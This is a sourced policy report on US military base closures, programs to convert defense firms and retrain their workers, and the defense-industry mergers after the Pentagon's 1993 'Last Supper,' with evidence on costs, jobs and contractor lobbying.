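Most of those communities were doing reasonably well. In the first seven months of 2004, 43 of the 62 had unemployment at or below the national rate of 5.8 percent, and 30 had faster growth in income per person than the national average from 1999 to 2001. GAO's *Military Bases* (2018) found a similar pattern among 20 communities that lost major bases in the 2005 round. Eleven had unemployment at or below the national rate in 2016, and 11 had above-average income growth over the previous decade. But GAO cautioned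 that its comparison does not separate the effect of a closure from other influences on the local economy. A prosperous suburb might have grown even faster if its base had stayed open, and a poor county might have had high unemployment even without a closure.

The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2011) describes a 2001 study of bases closed between 1971 and 1994. The study estimated job multipliers below one, meaning that fewer than one local job was lost in total for each job removed from a base, so the closures did not cause a wider collapse in employment. Most of the lost jobs belonged to military personnel who transferred away, and income per person changed little on average. The Congressional Research Service adds that places already in decline may suffer more.

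Rowley and Stenberg's *A Comparison of Military Base Closures* examined 83 counties where bases closed between 1961 and 1990. A third of the counties never regained as many civilian jobs as they had lost. The losses tended to be a larger share of employment outside metropolitan areas.

### Losing contracts instead of a base

Research on weapons contracts finds larger regional effects. Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu (2026), in *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market*, used state contract records from 1951 to 2000. To separate the effect of military spending from other causes of growth, they examined periods when strategic considerations changed what the Pentagon bought. After the Korean War, for example, it bought fewer tanks and trucks and more missiles, which moved money from the industrial Midwest to the Mountain West and Florida. A typical state that gained from this shift ended up with about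 14 percent more manufacturing jobs per resident, relative to a typical state that lost.

Over the whole period, a 10 percent fall in a state's military contracts was associated with a roughly 0.9 percent fall in manufacturing jobs per resident. Kuziemko and colleagues estimate that the decline in defense production between the 1950s and the 1990s explains 29 percent of the national decline in manufacturing jobs per resident. Research contracts had little or no effect on manufacturing employment, so a region could keep its weapons laboratories and still lose factory work.

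Many of the people displaced when a base closes are soldiers, who keep their jobs and move elsewhere, while the workers on a closed production line are residents, most of whom stay. This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of findings, and it makes the recovery of base towns a poor guide to what happens when a weapons plant closes. Retraining workers from such plants was a separate difficulty.

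### Aid, land and cleanup

Federal agencies spent about $1.9 billion on communities and workers affected by the first four rounds, or roughly $14,700 for each civilian job lost. The Federal Aviation Administration gave the most, $760 million, to convert military airfields. The Commerce Department spent $611 million, largely on roads, utilities and demolition, and the Labor Department spent $223 million on retraining. The Pentagon's Office of Economic Adjustment spent $280 million helping communities plan the reuse of their bases. A community usually formed a local redevelopment authority to write the plan, and the Pentagon was legally required to give that plan considerable weight.

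Communities probably gained more from cheap land than from the grants. The Pentagon expected to earn $4.7 billion by selling its old bases but took in about $595 million. GAO attributes the shortfall mainly to Congress and the executive branch deciding to help communities instead. Local governments could get land for schools, parks and airports at little or no cost, and from fiscal 2000 they could also get it free for projects that created jobs.

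Contamination often delayed the transfers. By September 2004 the Pentagon had handed over 72 percent of 504,000 surplus acres, and another 18 percent was under lease. Nearly all the land the Air Force still held, and most of what the Army held, needed cleanup first. The Pentagon expected cleanup for the four rounds to cost a total of $11.9 billion, about six times the aid to communities. McClellan alone needed another $773 million, and the former Fort Ord in California still had unexploded shells on thousands of acres.

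Most of this help arrived after a base was already on a binding list. It made closures less painful, but the government did not need it to win each town's consent, whereas Carter had to win Sam Nunn's support for SALT II.

### Politics, overruns and the end of new rounds

BRAC never removed politics completely. In 1995 the commission voted to close the Air Force's repair depots at McClellan and Kelly, in two states with many electoral votes. President Clinton, who faced reelection the next year, could not remove them from the list without sending the whole list back. He approved it but promised to keep much of the work in place by hiring private companies. Republicans in Congress accused him of undermining the process, and many were unwilling to trust him with another round. Even so, by 2003 both sites had replaced less than half of the jobs they lost. The promise also did not solve the Pentagon's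 problem of unneeded space. Government Executive's *GAO questions base closure savings* (1998) reports that GAO still found excess capacity, particularly in repair depots.

The 2005 round damaged BRAC's reputation for saving money. According to GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012), the round's cost rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion, or 67 percent (53 percent after inflation). The expected net benefit over 20 years fell from $35.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Of the 182 recommendations, 75 would lose money over that period. Moving the Walter Reed Army hospital, for example, cost $2.7 billion instead of $1 billion, partly because Congress asked for a "world-class" replacement.

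Much of the overrun came from the Pentagon using a closure procedure to reorganize its forces and bring troops home from overseas. The department spent $24.5 billion on construction, compared with less than $7 billion in the first four rounds combined.

Congress has not authorized another round, though the Pentagon asked for one in every budget from fiscal 2013 through 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*. In 2017 the Pentagon estimated that it didn't need 19 percent of its base capacity, though critics objected to its use of 1989 as a baseline. Defense Secretary Ash Carter, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lack of BRAC Hinders Investment*, said Congress had stopped closures "for obvious reasons". The defense laws for fiscal 2019 expressly ruled out a new round but allowed governors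 to volunteer bases in their own states, which none had done by April 2019.

More recent bills follow the same pattern. A fiscal 2026 defense bill in the U.S. Congress included a Senate committee's proposal to prohibit closing the Army's own industrial sites. The House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 text has a title on base closures, but the title opens with money for the existing closure account, which mainly pays for cleanup and upkeep at bases from past rounds.

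The four rounds that cut bases at the lowest cost came as the Cold War ended and military budgets fell. Members of Congress already expected a smaller military and were mainly deciding where the losses would fall. The 2005 round came during two wars, when budgets were rising, and became a construction program. No arms treaty depended on any of the five rounds. Congress passed the first BRAC law five months after the Senate approved the INF Treaty, so senators did not need a promise of orderly closures to vote for it.

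## Evaluations of programs to convert defense firms and retrain workers

The first four rounds of base closures eliminated about 130,000 civilian jobs, but private defense companies cut more than ten times as many. *A Just Transition?* (Powers and Markusen, 1999) reports that defense-related employment in private companies fell from 3.5 million in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996. More than 900,000 of the 1.4 million lost jobs were in manufacturing. Over the same years, the Pentagon's spending on weapons and other equipment fell from $110 billion to $51 billion.

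Job losses were small for the country but severe in some places. *After the Cold War* (1992), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, predicted that up to 2.5 million defense-related jobs, including military posts, would disappear between 1991 and 2001. That would average 250,000 a year, or about 0.2 percent of American employment. But the Los Angeles region lost 127,000 aerospace jobs, 45 percent of its total, between 1988 and 1994.

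### Four meanings of conversion

People used the word "conversion" for several different changes. It could mean that a weapons plant started making civilian goods with the same workers, or that a defense company diversified by buying a civilian business. It could also mean that engineers turned a military technology into a civilian product, often at a new company, or that a laid-off worker found a civilian job.

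Moving a company or its technology into civilian markets did not guarantee jobs for its defense workers. Raytheon bought the appliance maker Amana in 1965 and used it to sell microwave ovens, which Raytheon had developed from military radar. By 1990 nearly half of Raytheon's sales were nonmilitary, but it had laid off 8,000 people as the Vietnam War wound down, mostly at defense plants around Boston. In 1969 six General Electric engineers founded Environment One to turn a submarine detector into an air pollution monitor. They succeeded, but they took only 20 laboratory workers with them.

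### Aircraft makers in the transit business

*Defense Companies*, the chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study that gives those examples, also describes the best-known attempts to convert whole plants. In the early 1970s, Boeing's helicopter division near Philadelphia was losing military orders and decided to build rail cars. The federal government was paying 80 percent of cities' capital costs for mass transit and developing a standard rail car. Boeing expected a national market of about 2,000 cars.

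Boston and San Francisco placed the first orders for the cars in 1973. Boeing accepted a tight schedule for Boston that left no time to test the new design in service. The first cars began running in January 1977, and within weeks they had problems with their brakes and other major parts. Boeing made more than 65 design changes in the first year and lost tens of millions of dollars on the contract.

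Boeing then fixed the problems. The rail cars it built for San Francisco and Chicago ran reliably for years, but it still left the business at the end of the 1970s. The government had given up on a standard car, so each city could demand its own design, and military orders were recovering. Even at its height, the rail car business employed only 550 people, while the helicopter plant had employed 13,000 during the Vietnam War.

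Rohr, which made housings for aircraft engines, won contracts to build 450 rail cars for the San Francisco area and 300 for Washington. It had bid below its expected costs to establish itself in the market. The cars were late and had persistent faults, and Rohr left the market in 1976. Two years later it sold its bus company to Grumman, a maker of Navy fighters. Grumman's engineers tested the new bus by computer and on a special track, but only briefly on ordinary streets with potholes. After the frame of a New York bus broke, Grumman agreed to repair some 2,900 buses. It sold the bus company in 1983.

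Rushed testing explains many of the faults, but even products that worked didn't always make money. Allied Signal, an aircraft equipment maker, dominated the North American market for electronic transit controls for 15 years and barely broke even. Its officials blamed habits from military work, in which engineers put performance ahead of cost.

Dependence on a single customer encouraged those habits. The Pentagon set detailed specifications and employed more than 25,000 auditors, investigators and inspectors. Contractors hired large staffs to deal with them and passed the cost on to the government, which a civilian competitor could not do. The contractors also had no dealers and little experience selling to the public. Raytheon, for example, needed Amana's sales network as well as its factories.

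The General Electric division that had developed heat shields for ICBMs did better, reducing the military share of its work from 100 to 50 percent between 1967 and 1980. With a Japanese partner, it built 450 factory-made houses for Saudi Arabia and earned $6 million. It lost interest in civilian projects when Reagan's military buildup offered better business. Both Boeing and General Electric treated civilian work as a stopgap until military orders returned, which suggests that conversion is hard to sustain if a company expects the cuts to be temporary.

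The famous failures may also make conversion look less successful than it was. In a 1991 survey of executives at 125 defense companies, half said they had tried a commercial venture in the previous five years, and half of those reported a success. But the survey apparently counted purchases of existing civilian businesses, which are easier than converting a plant.

### Where the conversion money went

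President Clinton's Defense Reinvestment and Conversion Initiative cost about $16.5 billion from 1993 to 1997. The table groups Powers and Markusen's annual figures and adds the Pentagon's payments toward contractors' merger costs.

| Purpose | Millions of dollars, 1993–97 |
|---|---|
| Technology Reinvestment Project | 1,369 |
| Other research, technology and manufacturing programs | 10,384 |
| Help for discharged soldiers and civilian Pentagon employees | 3,430 |
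| Aid to communities from the Pentagon, Commerce and Energy departments | 1,152 |
| Contractors' merger costs (through September 1996) | 179 |
| Retraining for private-sector defense workers | 159 |

About 70 percent of the money went to technology and manufacturing programs, and less than 1 percent went to retraining contractors' workers. That is about $114 in retraining money for each of the 1.4 million lost jobs, compared with roughly $14,700 in federal aid for each civilian job lost at a closed base. The comparison is rough because the base aid also paid for roads and airports, and defense workers could use general programs for the unemployed. But base towns clearly received much more targeted help.

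### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) paid for research on products with both military and civilian uses. Congress approved it near the end of the George H. W. Bush administration, and Clinton launched it in early 1993. He called it "Operation Restore Jobs," but according to *The Dual-Use Dilemma* in Issues in Science and Technology, the officials who ran it never regarded it as a jobs program. They doubted that defense contractors could compete in civilian markets and wanted them to find commercial partners instead. They mainly aimed to give the military cheaper access to commercial technology.

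In keeping with that aim, applicants had to form teams, typically of defense and commercial companies, and pay at least half the cost. They also had to show that the technology could survive commercially within five years without more federal money. Unions won the right to apply for grants, but they failed to get officials to consider job retention when choosing projects or to give extra money to companies that kept or added jobs.

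Congress soon demanded that the program focus more on military needs. In September 1994 it put the armed services on the council that ran the competitions, and in April 1995 it required them to hold a majority on the selection panels. GAO examined 11 randomly chosen projects and found that six served military needs directly and five indirectly (Cooper 1995, *Technology Reinvestment Project*).

One of those projects shows how the program's military and civilian aims could conflict. Hi-Shear Technology received a grant to adapt the explosive devices it made for space and defense into tools for freeing people from wrecked cars. The grant was meant partly to preserve work for military explosives experts. The company developed two metal cutters and sold them to the public, but it decided to use a different technology in one piece of equipment. Pentagon officials then cut the project's funding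 by $254,000 because the project was doing less to keep the explosives experts employed.

The Pentagon replaced the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) with a program more focused on military needs at the start of fiscal 1997. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies later reviewed 112 of TRP's 133 technology development projects. According to SSTI, an organization that follows technology policy, companies had already brought results from 33 percent of those projects to market. The reviewers also found that 33 percent had moved into military use, compared with an estimated 18 percent for traditional military research.

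This is the closest the evidence on TRP comes to a comparison group, but the comparison is weak. The 18 percent was an estimate, and officials had chosen TRP projects for their commercial promise. The Pentagon agency that ran TRP also paid for the review. Many recipients said a grant had sped up an investment they already planned, so some of the products would have appeared anyway. The review's figures also don't show whether defense workers kept their jobs.

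### Retraining

In 1991 the government added $150 million for displaced defense workers to the Labor Department's general retraining program. The department gave most of its retraining money to the states, which passed it to local agencies. These agencies helped people look for work and paid for courses that usually lasted 9 to 12 weeks. Longer courses were hard to afford because basic unemployment benefits lasted only 26 weeks. The White House expected about $178 million a year from the general program to reach defense workers, but Powers and Markusen put the actual figure at about $20 million.

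Nationally, 266,610 people from all industries completed the program in fiscal 1995, and 72 percent of them found jobs. Their average wage fell from $11.80 an hour before layoff to $10.70 at follow-up. Defense workers found jobs at about the same rate as other participants. These figures do not measure how much the program helped, because they include no similar workers who did not participate. The placement rate rose slightly after 1992, but the economy was also improving.

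The better local projects built on skills workers already had. General Dynamics' Electric Boat shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, had laid off more than 6,000 people since 1989. Its unions and the local training agency found that many of them could qualify for construction trades. Others took short courses in computer-controlled machining or fiber optics, which drew on their experience with metal and wiring. Local officials had first tried to revive the area through tourism, and some former shipyard workers ended up in low-wage jobs at a casino.

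The general retraining program outlasted the defense cuts, and its budget reached $1.35 billion in 1998. That July the Labor Department gained authority to use its demonstration money to train people who had not yet lost their jobs, an approach it had tried in the defense projects.

### Help for small suppliers

Small and medium-sized firms received about a third of Pentagon spending with American businesses. Many could convert more easily than the large contractors, because a machine shop can often make truck parts on the tools it uses for tank parts. One Massachusetts company that made optical instruments for inspecting gun barrels and aircraft engines moved successfully into medical equipment. Finding customers was harder than adapting production. *Defense Companies* describes another Massachusetts shop, with 17 skilled workers and an excellent reputation, whose owners spent most of their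 time looking for commercial work without much success.

The Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration had $435 million in conversion money from 1993 to 1997, but many communities spent their grants on projects that did not involve defense firms. The communities that did help defense suppliers ran seminars on civilian markets and advised firms on modernizing their plants. The Labor Department added nine grants of $400,000 to $1 million for projects from 1993 to 1995 that combined such advice with training for current employees.

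The results varied. AM General avoided a planned layoff of 400 workers in Indiana by adapting its military vehicle, the Humvee, for civilian buyers. A Connecticut firm found no market for the fuel pump it designed, but the training helped it sell more of its other commercial products and rehire some workers. Labor Department evaluators concluded that training current employees could stabilize a company's sales and save jobs. But the Massachusetts project, for example, chose firms that already had a plan to diversify, and those firms might have done well without a grant.

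### What happened to displaced workers

No national survey followed defense workers after they lost their jobs. Powers and Markusen estimate from regional studies and interviews that most of the workers displaced between 1987 and 1997 moved to jobs that paid less. Those who found work typically earned 20 to 40 percent less than before, and a sizable minority lost at least half their earnings.

The Los Angeles Times' *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry* reported on a study that used California unemployment records to track individual workers laid off in 1989 and in 1991–92. In the Van Nuys-Burbank area, 59 percent either remained unemployed or left the state. That figure probably exaggerates the hardship, since some of those who left may have moved to good jobs. Long-term joblessness, which the study defined as 27 weeks without work, affected 41 percent of engineers and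 42 percent of workers over 55.

*Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* also used California records, but it compared aerospace workers with workers from other durable-goods industries. Some aerospace workers suffered badly, but as a group their experiences were not appreciably different from those of the other workers. Research on other industries also suggests that aerospace workers' losses were not unusual. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* reports that long-serving Pennsylvania workers displaced in the early 1980s still earned about 25 percent less than expected five years later.

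The California comparison undercuts the claim that defense workers needed special help because they suffered unusual hardship. It does not show whether retraining worked, since it compared industries rather than people with and without training. Even if steelworkers fared just as badly, the government arguably still owed defense workers something because it had been their industry's main customer and had decided on the cuts.

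### Planned conversion or economic growth

Ann Markusen and other critics wanted the government to plan conversion. They argued that retraining could do little without suitable jobs to train for, so the government should replace some of its weapons orders with orders for civilian products such as pollution controls and electric vehicles. They pointed out that the Pentagon and NASA had helped create the semiconductor industry by guaranteeing it a market. Under Clinton, however, most of the savings from military cuts went to reducing the deficit.

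Powers and Markusen also blame federal policy for making layoffs larger than the budget required. At nine large contractors, sales fell 5.7 percent after inflation between 1989 and 1997, but employment fell by more than 11 percent. They attribute the gap partly to the Pentagon encouraging mergers and cost cutting. But they acknowledge that other manufacturers had been shedding workers for years, so defense companies might have cut jobs anyway.

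Others expected markets and general growth to provide new work for people. The Office of Technology Assessment supported aid but thought workers' prospects would "depend most fundamentally on growth in the national economy." After World War II, 12.4 million people left defense industries by 1948 with little difficulty. But carmakers could return to their prewar models, consumers had savings to spend, and the government had begun planning in 1943 for the end of war contracts.

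The 1990s did not settle the argument over planned conversion, because nobody tried it on a large scale. The strong economy probably did more than the small retraining programs to get people back to work, but it was less successful at replacing their pay. The transit ventures partly support the critics, because the government's retreat from a standard rail car was one reason Boeing left the business even after it had learned to build reliable cars. But the ventures also show that civilian orders would not have changed how contractors handled costs.

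### Did the programs buy consent to the cuts?

The main conversion programs came too late to win support for the first cuts. Military appropriations, adjusted for inflation, began falling in 1986, partly because of the budget deficit. The special retraining money became available only in 1991 and the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) began only in 1993, both after the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988.

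The programs could still have made later cuts easier to accept. Unions had usually fought to keep weapons contracts, but in the early 1990s many joined peace groups in calling for civilian investment. They did so after the layoffs had begun and got little of what they asked for. If legislators had demanded help for workers in return for their votes, the retraining budget would probably have been much larger. Congress also did not make companies prepare for cuts. A House bill would have required defense contractors to set up committees to plan for civilian production, but it was still in committee in early 1992.

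According to Powers and Markusen, opponents of deep cuts, including Pentagon officials, defense executives, members of Congress and some unions, lobbied successfully in 1993 to keep a substantial military industry. Sam Nunn had likewise made a bigger defense budget a condition of his support for SALT II.

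## Merger and cost records after the Pentagon's 1993 "Last Supper"

The United States kept a large arms industry after the Cold War, but with far fewer companies. At a private dinner in 1993, Pentagon leaders told executives that the budget could not support all their firms, and most of the large ones merged over the next few years. Government audits and company records show who gained from the mergers, but they provide less evidence about whether the surviving companies became politically stronger as a result.

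### The dinner

Norman Augustine, then head of Martin Marietta, described the evening in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023). Defense Secretary Les Aspin had invited 20 to 25 chief executives without telling them why. Augustine, who sat next to Aspin, asked him the reason, and Aspin told Augustine that he would find out in a few minutes and probably wouldn't like it.

After the meal, Aspin's deputy, William Perry, showed a chart of 16 categories of military equipment and the number of companies the Pentagon could afford to keep in each. It could afford only one company in seven of the categories and two in another six. The officials said the government would not decide which companies survived, and left the mergers to the executives. Augustine told a reporter the next day that the meal had been a "last supper."

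Perry came to regret the result. ExecutiveBiz reports that more than two decades later he said he had wanted a leaner industry and cheaper weapons but got "few large companies and less effective competition." According to Inside Defense, he advised later officials to be more explicit with industry than he had been.

### From 51 companies to five

Some large deals came before the dinner. Hughes bought General Dynamics' missile business in 1992, and that November Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace division. *Merger Mania* (Korb, 1996) put the value of military mergers at $300 million in 1991 and $14.2 billion in 1993. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994. Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995 and bought most of Loral the next year. In December 1996 Boeing announced it would buy McDonnell Douglas for $14 billion, and Raytheon then bought the defense businesses of Texas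 Instruments and Hughes.

Besides giving advice, the Pentagon helped with antitrust objections. Augustine recalled that when antitrust officials made the General Electric deal difficult, he told Perry to get the rest of the government "with the program," and the resistance eased. The government's tolerance of such mergers ended in 1997. On July 2 Joel Klein, the Justice Department's new antitrust chief, promised to preserve competition among defense companies. The next day Lockheed Martin announced an $11 billion bid for Northrop Grumman. The Justice Department sued to stop it in March 1998, and Lockheed Martin gave up that July. Augustine complained that nobody had told the industry about a new policy.

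The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), citing a 2002 commission on the aerospace industry, says that the number of "aerospace and defense prime contractors" fell from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Other companies also hold major weapons contracts. The same report names Oshkosh as a prime contractor for trucks and Huntington Ingalls for ships. Some companies that dropped out of the count stayed in business. General Electric, for example, sold its aerospace division but remained a large manufacturer.

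The department's counts of American suppliers by type of weapon are more informative.

| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable space rockets | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the decline had happened by 1998. Strategic missiles, the weapons that SALT and START limited, had only three suppliers even before the mergers.

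### Charging merger costs to the government

On June 3, 1993, the heads of Martin Marietta, Hughes, Lockheed and Loral wrote to John Deutch, the Pentagon's chief buyer. According to Multinational Monitor's *Defending Corporate Welfare* (1996), they warned that refusing to help with merger costs would discourage needed restructuring. Deutch, who had been a paid consultant to Martin Marietta for nine years, ruled on July 21 that companies could charge such costs to the government. Augustine remembered the dinner taking place that fall, but the encyclopedia entry *Last Supper (defense industry)* dates it to July 21, the day of Deutch's ruling. On either date, the companies had asked for the money before the dinner, where Perry showed them his chart.

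The rule applied to contracts whose price depends on the contractor's costs. When one company took over another's contracts, the Pentagon had previously refused to pay the cost of combining the two businesses. Under the new rule, it would pay if a contracting officer expected the merger to reduce the Pentagon's overall costs or preserve a critical capability. The merged company's customers each bore a share of the cost of closing plants, moving equipment and laying off workers. Officials projected that the Pentagon's share would average 56 percent, or $56 million of a $100 million restructuring.

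Deutch called the payment policy a clarification of existing rules and did not announce it. Korb, a critic of the payments, points out that the Pentagon's contract managers considered it a change, as did the Aerospace Industries Association, which liked the policy. Congress found out nine months later, when Martin Marietta asked for about $60 million after buying General Dynamics' space division for $208 million. Opponents in Congress called the payments "payoffs for layoffs."

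In 1994 Congress required a senior official to certify, using audited cost data, that savings should exceed costs. For mergers after September 1996, Congress required two dollars of projected savings for each dollar paid, unless the merger preserved a critical capability. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) gives the Pentagon's estimates of its own costs and savings from seven mergers.

| | Projected total | Estimated by late 1997 |
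|---|---|---|
| Restructuring costs paid | $856 million | $315 million |
| Savings | $4,118 million | $2,462 million |
| Net savings | $3,262 million | $2,148 million |

GAO accepted that restructuring had lowered the companies' operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could not tell how much this had reduced contract prices. Martin Marietta offered as evidence the unit price of some Navy test equipment, which fell about 2 percent, from $1,270,524 to $1,246,230, after the company bought the General Electric division. The company admitted that other factors, such as experience in making the equipment, had contributed to the drop.

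Some of the claimed savings would have happened without a merger. Lockheed Martin credited restructuring with eliminating 1,153 support jobs at one business in 1995, although Lockheed had forecast a cut of 849 there before the merger. GAO thought this might have inflated that year's claimed savings by $170 million. The savings were also slow to reach the Pentagon. Companies took an average of 21 months after announcing a merger to lower the rates they used to price new contracts, and in the meantime the Pentagon signed fixed-price contracts and changes worth about $3.9 billion with them.

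### Shareholders, executives and workers

Defense contractors' shareholders did well. By Korb's account, General Dynamics' shares rose 550 percent from 1991 as the company sold off divisions, and Northrop paid Grumman's shareholders $22 a share above the market price, a premium of nearly 40 percent. Lockheed Martin's shares rose 48 percent in the year to mid-1996. Korb doesn't compare these gains with the rest of the stock market, which was also rising, so they do not measure how much the mergers were worth.

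GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998) reports that seven mergers cut 17,859 workers or positions. The companies spent $115.4 million on severance pay, health benefits and job-hunting help, an average of about $6,500 per worker or position. Workers laid off from General Dynamics, Northrop and Vought received no severance pay because those companies had not offered it before the mergers.

Executives at Lockheed and Martin Marietta received $92 million in bonuses after their merger, according to Multinational Monitor. The company asked the government to cover $31 million of that, and the Pentagon gave preliminary approval for $16 million. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that Congress banned future payments of this kind but that officials used money from earlier budgets.

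The job figures cover only cuts that companies attributed to restructuring. Multinational Monitor expected the Lockheed Martin merger alone to eliminate 30,000 jobs, while GAO had counted 7,049 by early 1998. The seven mergers account for only 3 percent of the about 600,000 jobs that the Pentagon estimated defense-related industry would lose between 1993 and 1998.

Consolidation served the industry's owners well. A company with too few orders could sell its weapons business at a premium, and the buyer could close the surplus plants partly at public expense. The $315 million in restructuring payments was about twice what Clinton's conversion program spent on retraining contractors' workers. But it was small compared with the price of a single large merger, so antitrust regulators' tolerance of the mergers was probably worth more to the companies than the subsidy.

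### Did larger companies become more powerful?

Korb worried that Lockheed Martin, with 200,000 employees and facilities in nearly every state, would be hard for the political system to control. The fight over the merger payments gives some support to that concern. The House voted overwhelmingly to ban the payments in June 1996, but the Senate killed the ban in September after what a congressional aide described as full-time lobbying by Lockheed Martin. However, Congress tightened the rules twice, and the company could not save its bid to buy Northrop Grumman two years later.

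Arms exporters' political donations grew, but the pattern doesn't suggest that the mergers were the cause. *Peddling Arms, Peddling Influence Update* (Hartung 1997) found that the 25 largest arms exporters gave $10.8 million in the 1995–96 election cycle, 56 percent more than in 1991–92. Lockheed Martin gave more than a fifth of that total. Donations from the companies' political action committees (PACs) rose only 12 percent, about as fast as consumer prices. Most of the increase was "soft money," unlimited gifts to party committees, which other industries were also giving in much larger amounts than before.

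Mergers can reduce what companies may give through PACs, because a merged company's PACs share one legal limit per candidate. Lockheed Martin's PACs gave House Speaker Newt Gingrich $12,200, which was $2,200 over the limit, and the excess had to be returned.

Size may have helped the companies more as suppliers than as donors. A government with only one tank maker can't easily let that company fail or buy from another. In the decade to 2021, the Pentagon awarded only 15 to 40 percent of its spending on major weapons and equipment through competition. Yet the Department of Defense says studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and higher prices. If the large contractors gained bargaining power, they do not seem to have used it mainly to raise prices.

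### Arms exports and NATO enlargement

With fewer orders at home, contractors campaigned for foreign sales much more openly than they ever had against an arms treaty. They wanted the government to guarantee loans to foreign buyers, and in 1995 Congress authorized up to $15 billion in guarantees. The World Policy Institute's *Welfare for Weapons Dealers 1998* (1998) says the authorization followed seven years of lobbying, so the campaign began well before the big mergers.

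The companies also opposed a Code of Conduct bill that would have sharply restricted arms sales to dictatorships. The Senate defeated it 65 to 35 in July 1996. Hartung calculated that senators who voted against the bill received an average of $18,928 from exporters' PACs during the election cycle, compared with $3,840 for those who voted for it. But nearly 40 percent of the exporters' total donations that cycle arrived after August 1996, so some of the money may have been a reward for the vote. Much of it probably went to members who already agreed with the industry.

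Lockheed Martin and McDonnell Douglas also lobbied against a 25-year-old American ban on selling advanced fighters to Latin America. In the spring of 1996 they persuaded Senator Jesse Helms and Representative Bill McCollum to write to the secretary of state opposing it, and well over 100 members of Congress signed the two letters. A year later the Clinton administration let the companies give Chile's air force technical data on fighters, a large step toward ending the ban. This is a clearer case of contractors working to weaken a limit than any involving the Cold War treaties. But the ban was national policy, so a president could relax it without negotiating with a foreign government or asking the Senate.

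Contractors stood to gain another market from NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe. Bruce Jackson, Lockheed Martin's director of strategic planning, was also president of the U.S. Committee to Expand NATO and hosted dinners for senators. An official of the Aerospace Industries Association estimated the potential market for fighters alone at $10 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Expanding Nato Means Boon For Arms Makers*. Multinational Monitor's *Pentagon Welfare* reports that Lockheed Martin and the helicopter maker Bell helped fund lobbying by ethnic groups. An opinion article from the Brown University News Bureau says that contractors spent $51 million on lobbying over two years, mainly for NATO expansion. The claim that the money went mainly to NATO expansion is doubtful, since lobbying reports do not divide spending by subject.

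Jeremy Rosner, who ran the Clinton administration's campaign for Senate approval of NATO enlargement, calls Jackson's committee vital to the campaign, especially for reaching Republicans, in *Winning Congressional and Public Support for NATO Enlargement* (2019). He also lists endorsements from more than three dozen organizations, including the main labor federation and veterans' groups, and says the opposition never organized well. The Senate approved the first three new members 80 to 19 in April 1998. Rosner had reason to stress the breadth of his own coalition, but House Republicans had endorsed enlargement in 1994, two years before Jackson offered his help.

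Jackson denied that Lockheed Martin had paid for his groups. In *Bruce Jackson*, he told Evans that Eastern Europe was a tiny arms market compared with Singapore or Israel. Lockheed Martin did eventually benefit when Poland agreed in 2003 to buy 48 of its F-16 fighters, with $5.5 billion in financing that the American government guaranteed.

The NATO campaign may have damaged arms control indirectly. In a statement printed in the Arms Control Association's *Opposition to NATO Expansion* (1997), critics said that enlargement had already seriously delayed ratification of START II. The 1993 treaty would have banned MIRVs on ICBMs, but Russia had not yet approved it. If the critics were right, American contractors helped hold up the treaty by promoting a policy that Russia resented, without lobbying against the treaty itself. But the critics were arguing against enlargement, and contractors were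 only part of the coalition behind it.

### Would the companies have merged anyway?

*The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) argues that the dinner gets too much of the blame for consolidation. Foreign competition and debt had weakened the industry since the early 1980s, and many suppliers had already left. Perry's predecessors were giving much the same message in 1992. Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's chief buyer under President George H. W. Bush, told executives that mergers were inevitable and that the department would not pick the winners.

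Mullins also cites research by Nayantara Hensel, who found that defense mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. A later study by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield concluded that the industry would have consolidated without the Pentagon's explicit approval. The Department of Defense puts more weight on budgets, citing a 2018 study in which defense mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when military spending was falling and $4.5 billion a year during the growth after 2001. The 1990s can't show whether falling military budgets or the general merger boom mattered more, because they happened at the same time.

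Korb agreed that companies would have merged without a subsidy, since several had fought bidding wars over the firms for sale. If so, the government paid for changes it would have gotten anyway. Mullins accepts that official encouragement may have sped up the mergers and helped some avoid a justified antitrust challenge. The blocked Northrop Grumman deal shows that the government could have stopped others.

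### Concentration in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the Pentagon promised closer review of defense mergers, but the most visible disputes since then have been about how the large contractors behave. In 2025 both houses of Congress passed versions of a rule guaranteeing the military the right to repair its own equipment, and the White House supported it. Fox News' *Trump-backed military right to repair plan stripped from Congress' final defense bill* reports that the final bill left the rule out. The rule's sponsors accused Congress of siding with contractors. Like the 1996 ban on merger payments, the rule won a public vote and then failed at a later stage, which fits the theory that contractors have the most influence where voters are least attentive.

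Contractors have been less successful at protecting payments to shareholders. On January 7, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order against stock buybacks by companies that deliver weapons late. The Office of Senator Lee (2026) found that the four largest contractors that made such payouts in early 2025 cut them sharply in the first quarter of 2026. In March, lawmakers backed limits on payouts, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In September, Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) urged congressional negotiators to keep a related waiver requirement for contractors in the next defense bill.

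## Soviet documents and memoirs on the defense industry under Gorbachev

Soviet defense managers had no shareholders and no election campaigns to fund, and they argued with the leadership in closed meetings. Some of those arguments are now public because officials kept papers and wrote memoirs. According to these sources, the industry often got weapons programs approved, but neither it nor the military could stop the INF Treaty from covering a new missile.

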